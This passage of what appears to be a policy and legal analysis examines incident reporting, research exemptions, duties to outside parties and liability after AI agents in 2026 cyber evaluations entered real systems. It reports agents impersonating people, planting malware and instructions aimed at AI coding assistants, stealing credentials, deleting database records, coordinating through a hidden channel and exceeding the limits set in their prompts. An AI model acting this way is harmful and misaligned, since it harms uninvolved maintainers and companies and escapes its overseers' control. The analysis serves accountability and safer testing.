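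A serious incident, under Article 3(49), is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Hacking is not on the list as such. It appears in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, which also replaces "undue delay" with fixed periods for the initial report:

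- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations.

The periods start when the provider learns that its model was involved. Until an incident is resolved, the provider updates its report at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta declined to sign, but Article 55 still applies to it.

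AISI's case probably did not have to be reported under these rules. The agent's code ran in GitHub's isolated containers and briefly in a student's container, and nobody has established any damage. The code of practice mentions cyberattacks, so a cautious provider might have reported the attempt, but it is hard to call a failed attack a serious breach.

Opus 4.7's break-in is a much stronger candidate for mandatory reporting. It was a cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense, and if the data described people in the EU, it may also have infringed their data protection rights. It is arguable whether a breach of several hundred rows is "serious", though the deletion of records supports saying that it was. Anthropic had identified the incident by 24 July, so the five-day period, if it applied, ended around 29 July. Anthropic published its account on 30 July. Only Anthropic would have had to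 report, since Irregular does not provide the model.

OpenAI's conduct shows how open the word "serious" is to interpretation. The company reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, filed no formal report on its agents' activity at RubyGems, the software registry, or on the German wiki that they had used as a message board. Independent researchers revealed the RubyGems case and said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be, although the article's headline implies that OpenAI broke the rules. If OpenAI's description is right, it was probably not required to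 file a report.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) also concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

All of this assumes that the AI Act applies to a developer's tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they are placed on the market or put into service. Lawyers quoted in October argued that this exclusion puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg, the Commission argues that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

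The lawyers' reading of Article 2(8) is the more straightforward one, and it is strongest for the internal research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI never planned to release that model, so it is hard to say when, if ever, the exclusion stopped applying to it.

But the exclusion covers only the period before a model reaches the market. Its wording doesn't cover a cyber evaluation of a model that customers in the EU are already using, even if the developer ran the same test before release. This could also affect AISI's test. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation, and supplying a model to selected customers in the EU as part of a business may be enough to place it on the market there.

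The Commission can also cite Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the *development* of a model as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything a developer did before release were exempt. A developer can answer that the duty begins only once a model is on the market and then requires the developer to look back at how it was built, and the text allows both readings.

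Article 2(8) makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act does cover. The agents reached real companies, but the Act defines such testing narrowly, as temporarily testing an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the Act. Irregular meant its environments to be simulations and connected them to the internet by mistake. AISI opened its connection on purpose, but the target was a simulated network, and AISI was not checking compliance with European law. The Act's detailed rules for such tests, which include reporting serious incidents to a national authority, concern high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or policing.

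The exception is therefore a weak basis for a case against either company. Article 55's reference to development is a better basis, and evidence that the model was already on sale in the EU would be the best.

### The Commission's inquiries

The duty to report has applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

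The Commission first used these powers in August, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information about their incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office considered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the companies.

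By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report of 4 December that it was preparing to do so, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. The answer could matter a good deal, because neither company has said publicly where all the organisations its models entered are based.

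### Duties on the organisation an agent enters

Article 2(8) also requires exempt research to comply with other EU law, some of which applies whatever technology caused a breach. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that decides how and why it holds personal data must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people concerned. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* notes that the GDPR reporting duty applies alongside the AI Act's, so a report under one does not satisfy the other.

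The duty to report falls on the victim. In the Irregular case, that is the company whose database Opus 4.7 entered, provided the GDPR applies to it. If the company had not noticed the intrusion, the 72-hour reporting period could begin only when Anthropic told it. The GDPR's breach rules did not require Anthropic to do so, because it was not handling the data on the company's behalf. Any warning to the people whose data was exposed would then depend on Anthropic, whose test had caused the intrusion, choosing to tell the company.

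Anthropic and Irregular may also have kept some of the data in their transcripts. Data protection law would then govern how they store and share it, but they would have to report a breach of their own only if they lost control of those copies.

Cyber incident laws apply to particular kinds of organisation or data. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. American companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every American state also has a breach notification law, usually limited to certain kinds of data, such as a name together with a social security number. A small company that lost several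 hundred rows of data might have to report under one of these rules or under none, depending on its business, its location and what the rows contained.

The maintainer in AISI's case probably had nothing to report under any of these laws, because the agent did not enter any customer database of his and the attack on his project failed.

### What British law requires of AISI

The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and no UK law requires AISI to report an incident merely because it happened in an AI test. The European duty does not apply to AISI because it is not the provider of the models it tests.

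AISI must follow the UK GDPR, which has the same 72-hour rule. Its parent department would have to notify the data protection regulator if, for instance, an agent leaked personal data that AISI held. Nothing in AISI's published account suggests such a leak. The agent did collect information about the maintainers and write to them under false names. That raises questions about whether AISI used their data lawfully, but it was not a breach of AISI's security.

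The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations require operators of essential services and certain digital providers, such as cloud companies, to report serious disruptions. AISI is neither, so the regulations do not apply to it. Internal government security policy may have required AISI to inform other parts of government, but such a policy gives outsiders no right to be told. AISI's August report was therefore voluntary under British law.

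### Proposals to widen the duty

A law that covered the cases of 2026 would need a lower threshold for reporting and a duty on whoever runs the test. Most proposals focus on the threshold. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report the incidents that would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. As they argue, the present rules require a developer to establish deception and increased risk before it reports, though the purpose of a report is to help others find out whether either was present. They would also extend visibility to models that developers use only internally, and let an agency revise the list of reportable events as it learns more.

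Agents often misbehave in tests, so whether authorities would receive too many trivial reports depends on what triggers the duty to report. If developers had to report every unauthorised entry into a real system, Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts would have produced four reports, plus any lesser entries it passed over, which any agency could handle. Near misses, such as an agent using a gap in a sandbox without reaching any outside party, are more common. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reporting for less urgent events, and would let companies submit anonymised and combined figures. Combined figures would suit near misses well, because other evaluators need to know which kinds of fault keep recurring far more than they need company names.

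Developers also worry about having to report during an emergency, when staff should be fixing the security flaw. A brief initial notice, followed by a full report after the emergency, would solve most of this problem. Sending similar reports to several agencies is a more lasting burden. The Illinois bill partly addresses it by letting a developer comply by following a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least roughly as strict.

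The hardest objection to a wider reporting duty is that it gives companies more reason not to look for incidents. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in tying reports to risk assessments that have no minimum standard, because a company can then skip the assessment or do it badly. Without a duty to search old runs, a wider reporting duty might therefore produce fewer reports than its supporters expect.

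Proposals say much less about external evaluators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that earlier proposals for reporting systems had conflicting designs and aims, and that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made such reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. The American laws that followed also focus on developers. One reason for this focus is that a developer has money, lawyers and control over the model, while a university group may have none of these. But an evaluator may learn of an incident before the developer does, as AISI did in July and Irregular did with the break-in during its test of OpenAI's models. A duty to notify the developer and a public authority would take even a small group only an hour or two to meet, if the notice needed just the date, the model and a few plain sentences about the incident.

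It is also unclear whom a government institute should report to. AISI is part of the department responsible for AI policy, so a report to that department would stay within the same organisation. The NCSC has the technical knowledge to act on a report, but it helped AISI rebuild its controls and would to some extent be judging its own advice. A parliamentary committee is more independent but poorly placed to handle an urgent report of an unrepaired software flaw outside working hours. It would probably be sensible to tell the NCSC at once and the committee later, leaving the technical details out of the committee's report. For classified tests, such as those that CAISI's agreements allow, the first report would have to go to a body with clearance, and the public might learn only that an incident had occurred.

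## What do evaluators owe to open source maintainers and other outside parties?

Under the AI reporting laws, notices go to governments. None of these laws requires an evaluator to tell outside parties that its agent has lied to them, or to help them afterwards. In 2026, evaluators therefore mostly decided for themselves what notice and help outside parties received.

### The people the agents reached

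Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, wanted an internship and had received more than 20 rejections over the summer. He was looking for open source projects to help with because some employers judge applicants by their GitHub activity. In a Reuters interview that Carrier Management (2026) republished, he said he found a pull request to a network scanning program, saw that it hid malware and posted a warning. Two accounts replied with detailed explanations of why he was wrong. Both belonged to AISI's Mythos 5 agent, which had given one of them the identity of an engineer in Germany.

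Demir said the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". Anthropic's Claude chatbot helped him check his reasoning, and he stood by his warning. The agent used a different Claude model. According to SC Media, he also found the hidden instructions for AI coding assistants that the agent had planted in a second project by the same developer. He thought he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

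AISI found no real-world harm, which may be right if harm means damaged systems. That definition leaves out the effects on Demir. He gave up his time and ran hostile code in a container to prove his point, and two apparent strangers publicly disputed his competence on the site where he hoped employers would notice him.

The maintainer closed the pull request "for security reasons", and Reuters could not reach him for comment. An evaluator can't promise anonymity to someone its agent has contacted in public. AISI withheld the maintainer's name and the name of his project, but reporters identified the project from the public discussion on GitHub, and SC Media printed his username.

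Withholding names also affected companies that had nothing to do with the tests. Anthropic did not name the security company whose scanner ran the malicious PyPI package, and its description fitted many firms. In *Anthropic Incident*, Sharma (2026) wrote that several people had asked whether the victim was his own firm, StepSecurity. The firm asked Anthropic, which confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not the victim. Sharma's post also advertises StepSecurity's products, but the problem was real and Anthropic's response was reasonable.

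Corgea (2026), another security vendor, points out that Anthropic did not publish the package's name. This omission is harder to defend. Any organisation could have used the name to search its own records for the package. Instead, the owners of the 15 systems that ran the code had to rely on Anthropic or PyPI to find them.

Some outside parties have nobody to represent them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteer researchers kept finding sites where agents had gathered, besides the abandoned German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. The owner of an abandoned site is unlikely to notice or complain, so the volunteers did the searching.

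### What the evaluators did afterwards

AISI and GitHub worked together on the cleanup, and GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake accounts under its policies on deception and hacking. AISI also contacted the maintainer, Demir and the other affected parties. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, presents this response to its clients as an example and warns that other organisations may have no comparable process.

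People have to do this work, because stopping an agent does not undo its actions. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, models that gave up the attack typically left in place what the agent had already done to the maintainer. An evaluator therefore needs a list of every account, file and message from the run. In AISI's case, the list would include a fake bot message from the extracts Willison published. The message was addressed to the next AI agent that read it and said the maintainer had approved the pull request. An assistant could act on a message like that months later.

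Anthropic worked on repairs with the two organisations it first reached and kept trying to contact the third. PyPI's security systems had already removed the malicious package, so Anthropic gave PyPI's staff the technical details. Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI has one full-time safety specialist, Mike Fiedler, who works with a handful of volunteers. They handled more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and closed 92% of them within a day. One more report would not overwhelm them, but Anthropic, a well-funded developer, still added to the work of a small team that depends on volunteers.

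Less is public about Irregular's response to the break-in by OpenAI's models. Hexnode, a software vendor, says Irregular paused the tests, started repairs and notified those affected, although OpenAI's wording did not make clear who notified them. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes a statement in which Irregular calls the field "emerging and deeply complex" and argues that the incidents show the need for rigorous testing. The quoted passages do not include an apology to the website's owner.

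Neither AISI nor Anthropic apologised in its first public account or mentioned paying anyone, though either may have apologised in private. Anthropic came closest to a public apology when it promised to approach the repairs to its testing "as if the responsibility were ours alone". AISI advised organisations to check code from outsiders carefully. The advice is sound, but the maintainer and Demir had already done this, and they had needed to because of AISI's agent.

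### Research on people who never agreed to it

Network researchers have faced this problem before. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, which adapts the ethics of research on human subjects to research on computers and networks. Three of its principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, which set the American standard for medical and behavioural research. Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh likely harms against benefits, reduce the harms and repair those that occur. Justice concerns who bears the burdens and who benefits. The Menlo Report adds a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for results.

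Consent is hard to apply to AISI's case because the agent found the maintainer through a coincidence of names, so nobody could have asked him in advance. Beneficence is much easier to apply. An evaluator that gives a hacking agent an open internet connection can foresee that the agent may reach somebody, even if it can't foresee whom. AISI had weighed that risk for earlier models, but without involving the people exposed to it. Justice is also relevant, since maintainers benefit from safer AI like everyone else, but in July a volunteer and a student bore burdens that AISI had not planned for.

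The closest precedent is a 2020 study by two University of Minnesota researchers, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, who tested whether someone could slip a flaw into the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by hiding it in a useful-looking fix. They sent a few such patches to kernel maintainers under false names. By their own account, they warned the maintainers before anyone merged the code. They did not ask for consent, because maintainers who expected flawed patches would have looked harder. The university's ethics board had decided that the study was not human subjects research.

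In April 2021, after more questionable patches arrived from the university, the senior kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman barred all contributions from it. The researchers apologized publicly and withdrew their paper. Kernel developers then reviewed 435 changes by people at the university. They found 349 correct and 39 still in need of repair, while most of the others had already been fixed or no longer mattered. Because maintainers could no longer trust the university's other contributions, a few test patches had created far more work for the project than just reading them.

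AISI's agent used much the same method as Wu and Lu, including the false names and the working fix. AISI is less blameworthy because it had not meant to involve any maintainer, whereas Wu and Lu picked their subjects. But AISI's test was more dangerous in one way, because Wu and Lu knew which patches were bad and could stop a maintainer from merging one. AISI did not know that its agent had submitted anything until the alarm on 28 July. If the maintainer had accepted the code before then, nobody at AISI could have warned him.

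Intent is therefore a poor test of whether an evaluation needs ethical review. A board that asked only whether a study had human subjects would have approved AISI's test as readily as Minnesota's study. It would do better to ask whom the agent could reach and who would notice if it reached them.

An evaluator can study deception without involving outsiders, as AISI did in its later experiments with simulated maintainers. However, some models, particularly GPT-6 Astra, recognised the simulation. An evaluator that needs more realistic reactions could hire programmers to maintain projects on a closed copy of a code-sharing site. The programmers would behave less naturally than real maintainers because they would know that some contributions might come from an agent, but they would have agreed to take part.

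### What a penetration tester settles in advance

Penetration testers break into computer systems with the owner's permission. Before they start, they and the client agree on rules of engagement, which normally list the systems the testers may attack, the permitted methods and hours, and an emergency contact on each side. The owner authorises the test in writing, and careful testers confirm that the listed addresses belong to the client. The client can't authorise an attack on a system that belongs to someone else, such as a cloud provider, so the testers get that owner's permission or leave the system alone.

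Security testers can be arrested if they get permission from the wrong party. Iowa's state court administration hired two testers from the security firm Coalfire to test the security of courthouses, and they carried a letter of authorisation. In 2019, the sheriff of Dallas County arrested them in the courthouse there because the county owned the building and had not agreed to the test. Prosecutors dropped the charges some months later.

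The ownership check would have caught the name clash in Irregular's environments. Penetration testers also treat anything not listed as in scope as off limits, and that rule is just as relevant to AISI. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) concludes from the prompt AISI published that the models found loopholes in the rules and did not break them. That is a fair reading of the attack on the open source project, since the prompt set no limits on internet use, but it doesn't fit the runs in which Mythos 5 attacked a system that the prompt had ruled out. A professional tester would not have seen a loophole in either case. Evaluators can add the scope rule to the prompt in one sentence, though they can't count on the model to follow it.

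The practice fits outsiders less well. Rules of engagement protect the client and the tester, who both sign them. Demir didn't know there was a test, had signed nothing, and had no number to call.

Researchers who scan the whole internet commonly send their traffic from fixed addresses, put up a web page there that explains the study, and stop scanning anyone who objects. An evaluator that needs a live connection could meet part of its duty to outside parties by doing the same and staffing a contact address for as long as the agents run. This works only if the agent can't hide where its traffic comes from, so the evaluator would have to block services like Tor and the other proxy that AISI's agent used.

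Identification is harder on a site like GitHub, because a maintainer sees an account and not a network address. An agent that said it was part of a security test would persuade few people to accept its code, but evaluators should not be persuading strangers to accept it anyway. An honest label would also help maintainers who already deal with agents from other sources. Tom's Hardware reports that after Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected an agent's code, the agent published an article attacking him. No evaluator was involved, but someone in Shambaugh's position needs to know who is running the agent and can switch it off.

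### When the finder has already broken in

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way to handle a flaw in someone else's software. The finder reports the flaw privately, gives the owner time to fix it, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearing house for such reports, allows 45 days by default, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90.

Anthropic followed roughly this order in July when it contacted the owners, helped with repairs and then published. It published three days after first trying to reach them, far short of 45 days. However, the longer periods protect the users of a named product, and Anthropic did not name any of the organisations.

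The practice assumes that the finder stops once the flaw is proven. Claude then took credentials and data, so a description of the flaw would not have been enough for the owners. They also needed to know what Claude had copied, changed or deleted, which passwords it had used and when, and what the evaluator would do with its copies of their data. They needed to know quickly, because the stolen passwords would work until someone changed them.

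The maintainer in AISI's case had no flaw to fix, but he could use a list of the accounts, emails and files that came from the agent, so that he could delete them and trust the rest of his correspondence again. Trust matters here because, as Gooding explains, maintainers judge a contribution partly by the contributor's history and by what other users say about it, and the agent had faked both.

Package registries offer a better model than vulnerability disclosure for this kind of notice. After attackers stole publishing credentials from some Python projects, Fiedler cancelled the affected credentials and emailed the maintainers himself. Evaluators could do the same by having a named person tell each affected party what happened to them and what has already been done about it.

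### Genuine flaws, and who fixes them

Evaluations create work for maintainers even when nothing goes wrong. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, Irregular found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, and someone has to fix each one. There are no public totals for flaws found in evaluations. The closest figures come from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. Glasswing is not an evaluation, but it uses the same kind of model on the same kind of software.

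Glasswing gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview. In its first month or so, Glasswing helped find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos AI Finds 10,000 High-Severity Flaws in Widely Used Software* (2026). Volunteers often have to fix the flaws in open source software.

If a maintainer needed just two hours to read, reproduce and answer each report, 1,000 reports would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. Writing and testing the fixes would take more time.

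Maintainers complained about this burden before Glasswing began. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained the widely used library libxml2 as a volunteer, was spending several hours a week on security reports. In June 2025 he announced that he would treat them like any other bug report and no longer keep them secret until a deadline. Later that year the developers of FFmpeg, a video-processing project that relies heavily on volunteers, objected when Google's AI found flaws in their code and Google left them to do the repairs. They wanted Google to send patches or money. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data transfer tool curl, ended its payments for bug reports in January 2026 because too many reports were worthless.

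Stenberg's complaint was about the quality of the reports, not the use of AI. A few months earlier he had welcomed a list of possible flaws that a researcher had found with AI tools, and the curl project made dozens of fixes as a result. Before sending a useful report, the sender has confirmed that the flaw exists and checked that nobody has already reported it. The report includes a short way to reproduce the problem and, where possible, a tested patch. The sender should also put the most dangerous flaws first and ask how many reports the project can handle at a time.

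Evaluators can't simply wait until maintainers have time, though, because attackers may soon find the same flaws with similar models, and users stay exposed until the flaws are fixed. An evaluator that finds flaws faster than a project can repair them should therefore help with the repairs, by sending engineers or paying for them. Briefly's *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation* reports that Anthropic has agreed to give the foundation, which runs PyPI, that sum over two years, mainly for security. This is the right kind of help, but Anthropic announced it before its July disclosure, so it shouldn't be counted as compensation for the malicious package.

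### Should evaluators pay?

A duty to compensate is the hardest to find in existing practice. Penetration testing contracts usually settle which of the two parties pays for damage, and vulnerability disclosure has no rule for a finder who causes losses. Research ethics comes closest, since the Menlo Report says researchers should repair harm they cause. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reported that the British government did not immediately answer when asked whether anyone affected was considering legal action. An evaluator can offer compensation without waiting for a claim.

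Compensation for a maintainer could be small. If a maintainer spent twenty hours answering the agent, checking his accounts and reassuring his users, the total would be $2,000 at $100 an hour. A company whose database an agent entered would have larger costs, such as outside investigators and warnings to customers, and could send a bill. Developers already pay strangers who find flaws in their products. Demir found a serious failure in a government test and, as far as the public record shows, received only an explanation.

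In England and Wales, evaluators can apologise or offer redress, such as a payment, without that by itself being an admission of negligence under the Compensation Act 2006. The Treasury's spending rules also let government departments make payments they are not legally obliged to make. Transcripts usually show whom an agent contacted, which reduces the risk of paying false claims.

A fixed duty to pay could still deter a small university group, and insurance might be expensive while incidents are so hard to predict. The group could avoid most of the cost by keeping its agents offline. If it gives them internet access, it is choosing to put others at risk, and it should be able to pay for at least the time of the people its agents disturb.

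The table compares these possible duties with what the evaluators are known to have done.

| Duty | AISI's July test | Anthropic's July cases, in Irregular's environments | OpenAI's models, in Irregular's environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Left internet access open and did not tell agents to leave real people alone | Neither company checked every route to the internet | Irregular left the environment online by mistake and used a name that matched a real domain |
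| Identify oneself | The agent used false names; AISI told those affected afterwards | Anthropic identified itself afterwards | No details published |
| Notify | Told GitHub, the maintainer, Demir and other affected parties | Had told all three organisations by September, and also told PyPI | Those affected received notice; OpenAI did not specify from whom |
| Clean up | Removed the agents' traces with GitHub, which suspended accounts | PyPI removed the package; Anthropic supplied technical details but did not publish its name | Irregular began repairs; no details published |
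| Repair | No damage found | Worked with two organisations in July while trying to reach the third | Irregular began repairs; no details published |
| Compensate | No payment reported | No payment reported | No payment reported |
| Report flaws usefully | The attack relied on deception, so there was no software flaw to report | Worked with the owners it reached, but published the types of weakness before reaching the third | No details published |

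## Who is legally responsible when a tested agent enters a real system?

English and American law do not treat an AI agent as a person, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. Out-Law reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, started from this premise in its work on AI harms. A victim or prosecutor has to show that a person or organisation is responsible. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided who is responsible when an agent enters an outside party's system during a test, so much of the law below is unsettled.

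### Crimes that require knowledge

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a prosecutor must prove that someone made a computer perform a function in order to get access to a program or data, that the access they intended was unauthorised, and that they knew this at the time. An evaluator intends its agent to break into a test range that the evaluator controls. That access is authorised, so the evaluator does not commit the offence if the agent enters another system instead. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) likewise finds no sign of the required intent in OpenAI's case. It also raises the question of whether releasing such a system recklessly or negligently should be a crime.

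Section 3 of the Act does cover recklessness, but only as to whether an act will impair a computer or its data, and the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. When Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records from a real company's database, nobody at Anthropic or Irregular knew the model was in that company's system.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has a similar gap. Its main offences require someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation. One clause applies when a person does this and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that an evaluator could fall under this clause by running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some outside connection. But recklessness about damage is not enough, because the access itself must still be intentional.

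The two cited precedents have the same limitation because both involve software deliberately sent into other people's systems, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the sandbox. Robert Morris was convicted over a self-replicating program that he released in 1988. He meant it to enter other people's computers but misjudged the damage. In a 2021 case, Porsche had sent a software update to its customers' cars.

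Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, said in Johnson (2026), *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he would not be looking at a charge under the present Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

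The law professor Paul Ohm thinks the facts are closer to a crime. He told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment with a confession. But an employee has a state of mind, which American courts can attribute to the employer, and prosecutors lack that element here. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", but no court has yet attributed a model's reasoning to a company.

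### Whether earlier incidents change the answer

Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company could say it did not know its agents might enter a real system. He argues that after several incidents, any further incident is at least "knowing".

That probably goes too far for criminal law, because knowing that agents sometimes attack outsiders is different from knowing that this agent is about to enter this company's server. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points to wilful blindness as a possible way to establish knowledge. The doctrine treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, and that recklessness is not enough. An evaluator that switched off its network logs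 because it suspected a break-in might meet this test, but one that never thought to check the connection would not.

Earlier incidents matter much more where liability depends on what a reasonable evaluator would have foreseen. AISI is exposed on this point because it started a test, with internet access deliberately enabled, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's earliest break-ins, including the January one that it disclosed only in September, came before any of this publicity.

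OpenAI had its own warnings in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the agents in early July did not know what another team had seen. In 1987, an American appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees of a bank knew. Other courts have been reluctant to do this, especially for intent, so it is unclear whether OpenAI "knew" in the sense a prosecutor would need to prove.

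The federal government has sent mixed signals about prosecution. In June, President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but his order creates no new offence. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reported on 24 September that the FBI had not announced any investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested that the bureau would focus on people who build models to commit crimes. Lowenstein Sandler notes that Hugging Face had reported the break-in to its systems to law enforcement.

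### Why research protections don't fit

Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. An evaluator whose agent enters an outside system doesn't fit this definition well. Claude entered the real company's database to find a flag, and nobody was trying to test or improve that company's security. The policy also gives defendants no enforceable rights, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent victims from suing.

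The Computer Misuse Act was passed without a defence for security researchers. In December 2025 the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government wanted to create one for people who find and report vulnerabilities within set safeguards. Such a defence would help someone who probes a system to protect it, but not an evaluator that has no interest in the system its agent entered.

*Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, discusses a March 2024 call by 23 AI experts for legal protection of good-faith testing of AI systems. The experts worried that the companies whose models they tested might take legal action. AISI and Irregular face a different risk. They already have the developers' permission, but they lack permission from the outside party, which a developer cannot give.

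So the protections do little for evaluators. If nobody intended the access, the main offences don't apply and the evaluator doesn't need a safe harbour. The existing policy would probably not protect anyone who deliberately let an agent attack an outside party's server.

### The lawsuits so far

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in. LASST alleges that about 1,200 agents used a hidden channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It is seeking an injunction but not damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

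The case relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. California's computer crime law, like the federal one, also requires *knowing* access, so OpenAI could argue that it didn't know. The injunction LASST requests has the same weakness, because it would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" entering systems, through agents or otherwise.

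LASST must also show that it was harmed itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST has an arguable case on this point.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled the public about its testing. Neither claim requires him to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter a computer. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

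That number supports his case on foreseeability, depending on how many of the incidents came before July. It matters less for the fines he seeks, which are $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting every user who read a misleading statement would produce a far larger total. The injunction and the demand that OpenAI give up profits are more serious threats. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

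By early December, no prosecution over the 2026 incidents appears to have become public, nor has any lawsuit or settlement by anyone whose systems the agents entered. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack on his company a crime but said he did not want to sue, partly because a company of about 200 people lacks the legal resources (Novak (2026), *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the agents' full execution records. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin (2026), *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). A small company that learned of a break-in from Anthropic's email had much less bargaining power than Hugging Face, which had a business relationship and public attention.

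### What a victim must prove in negligence

Negligence fits these incidents better than computer crime because it doesn't require intent. In England, a victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

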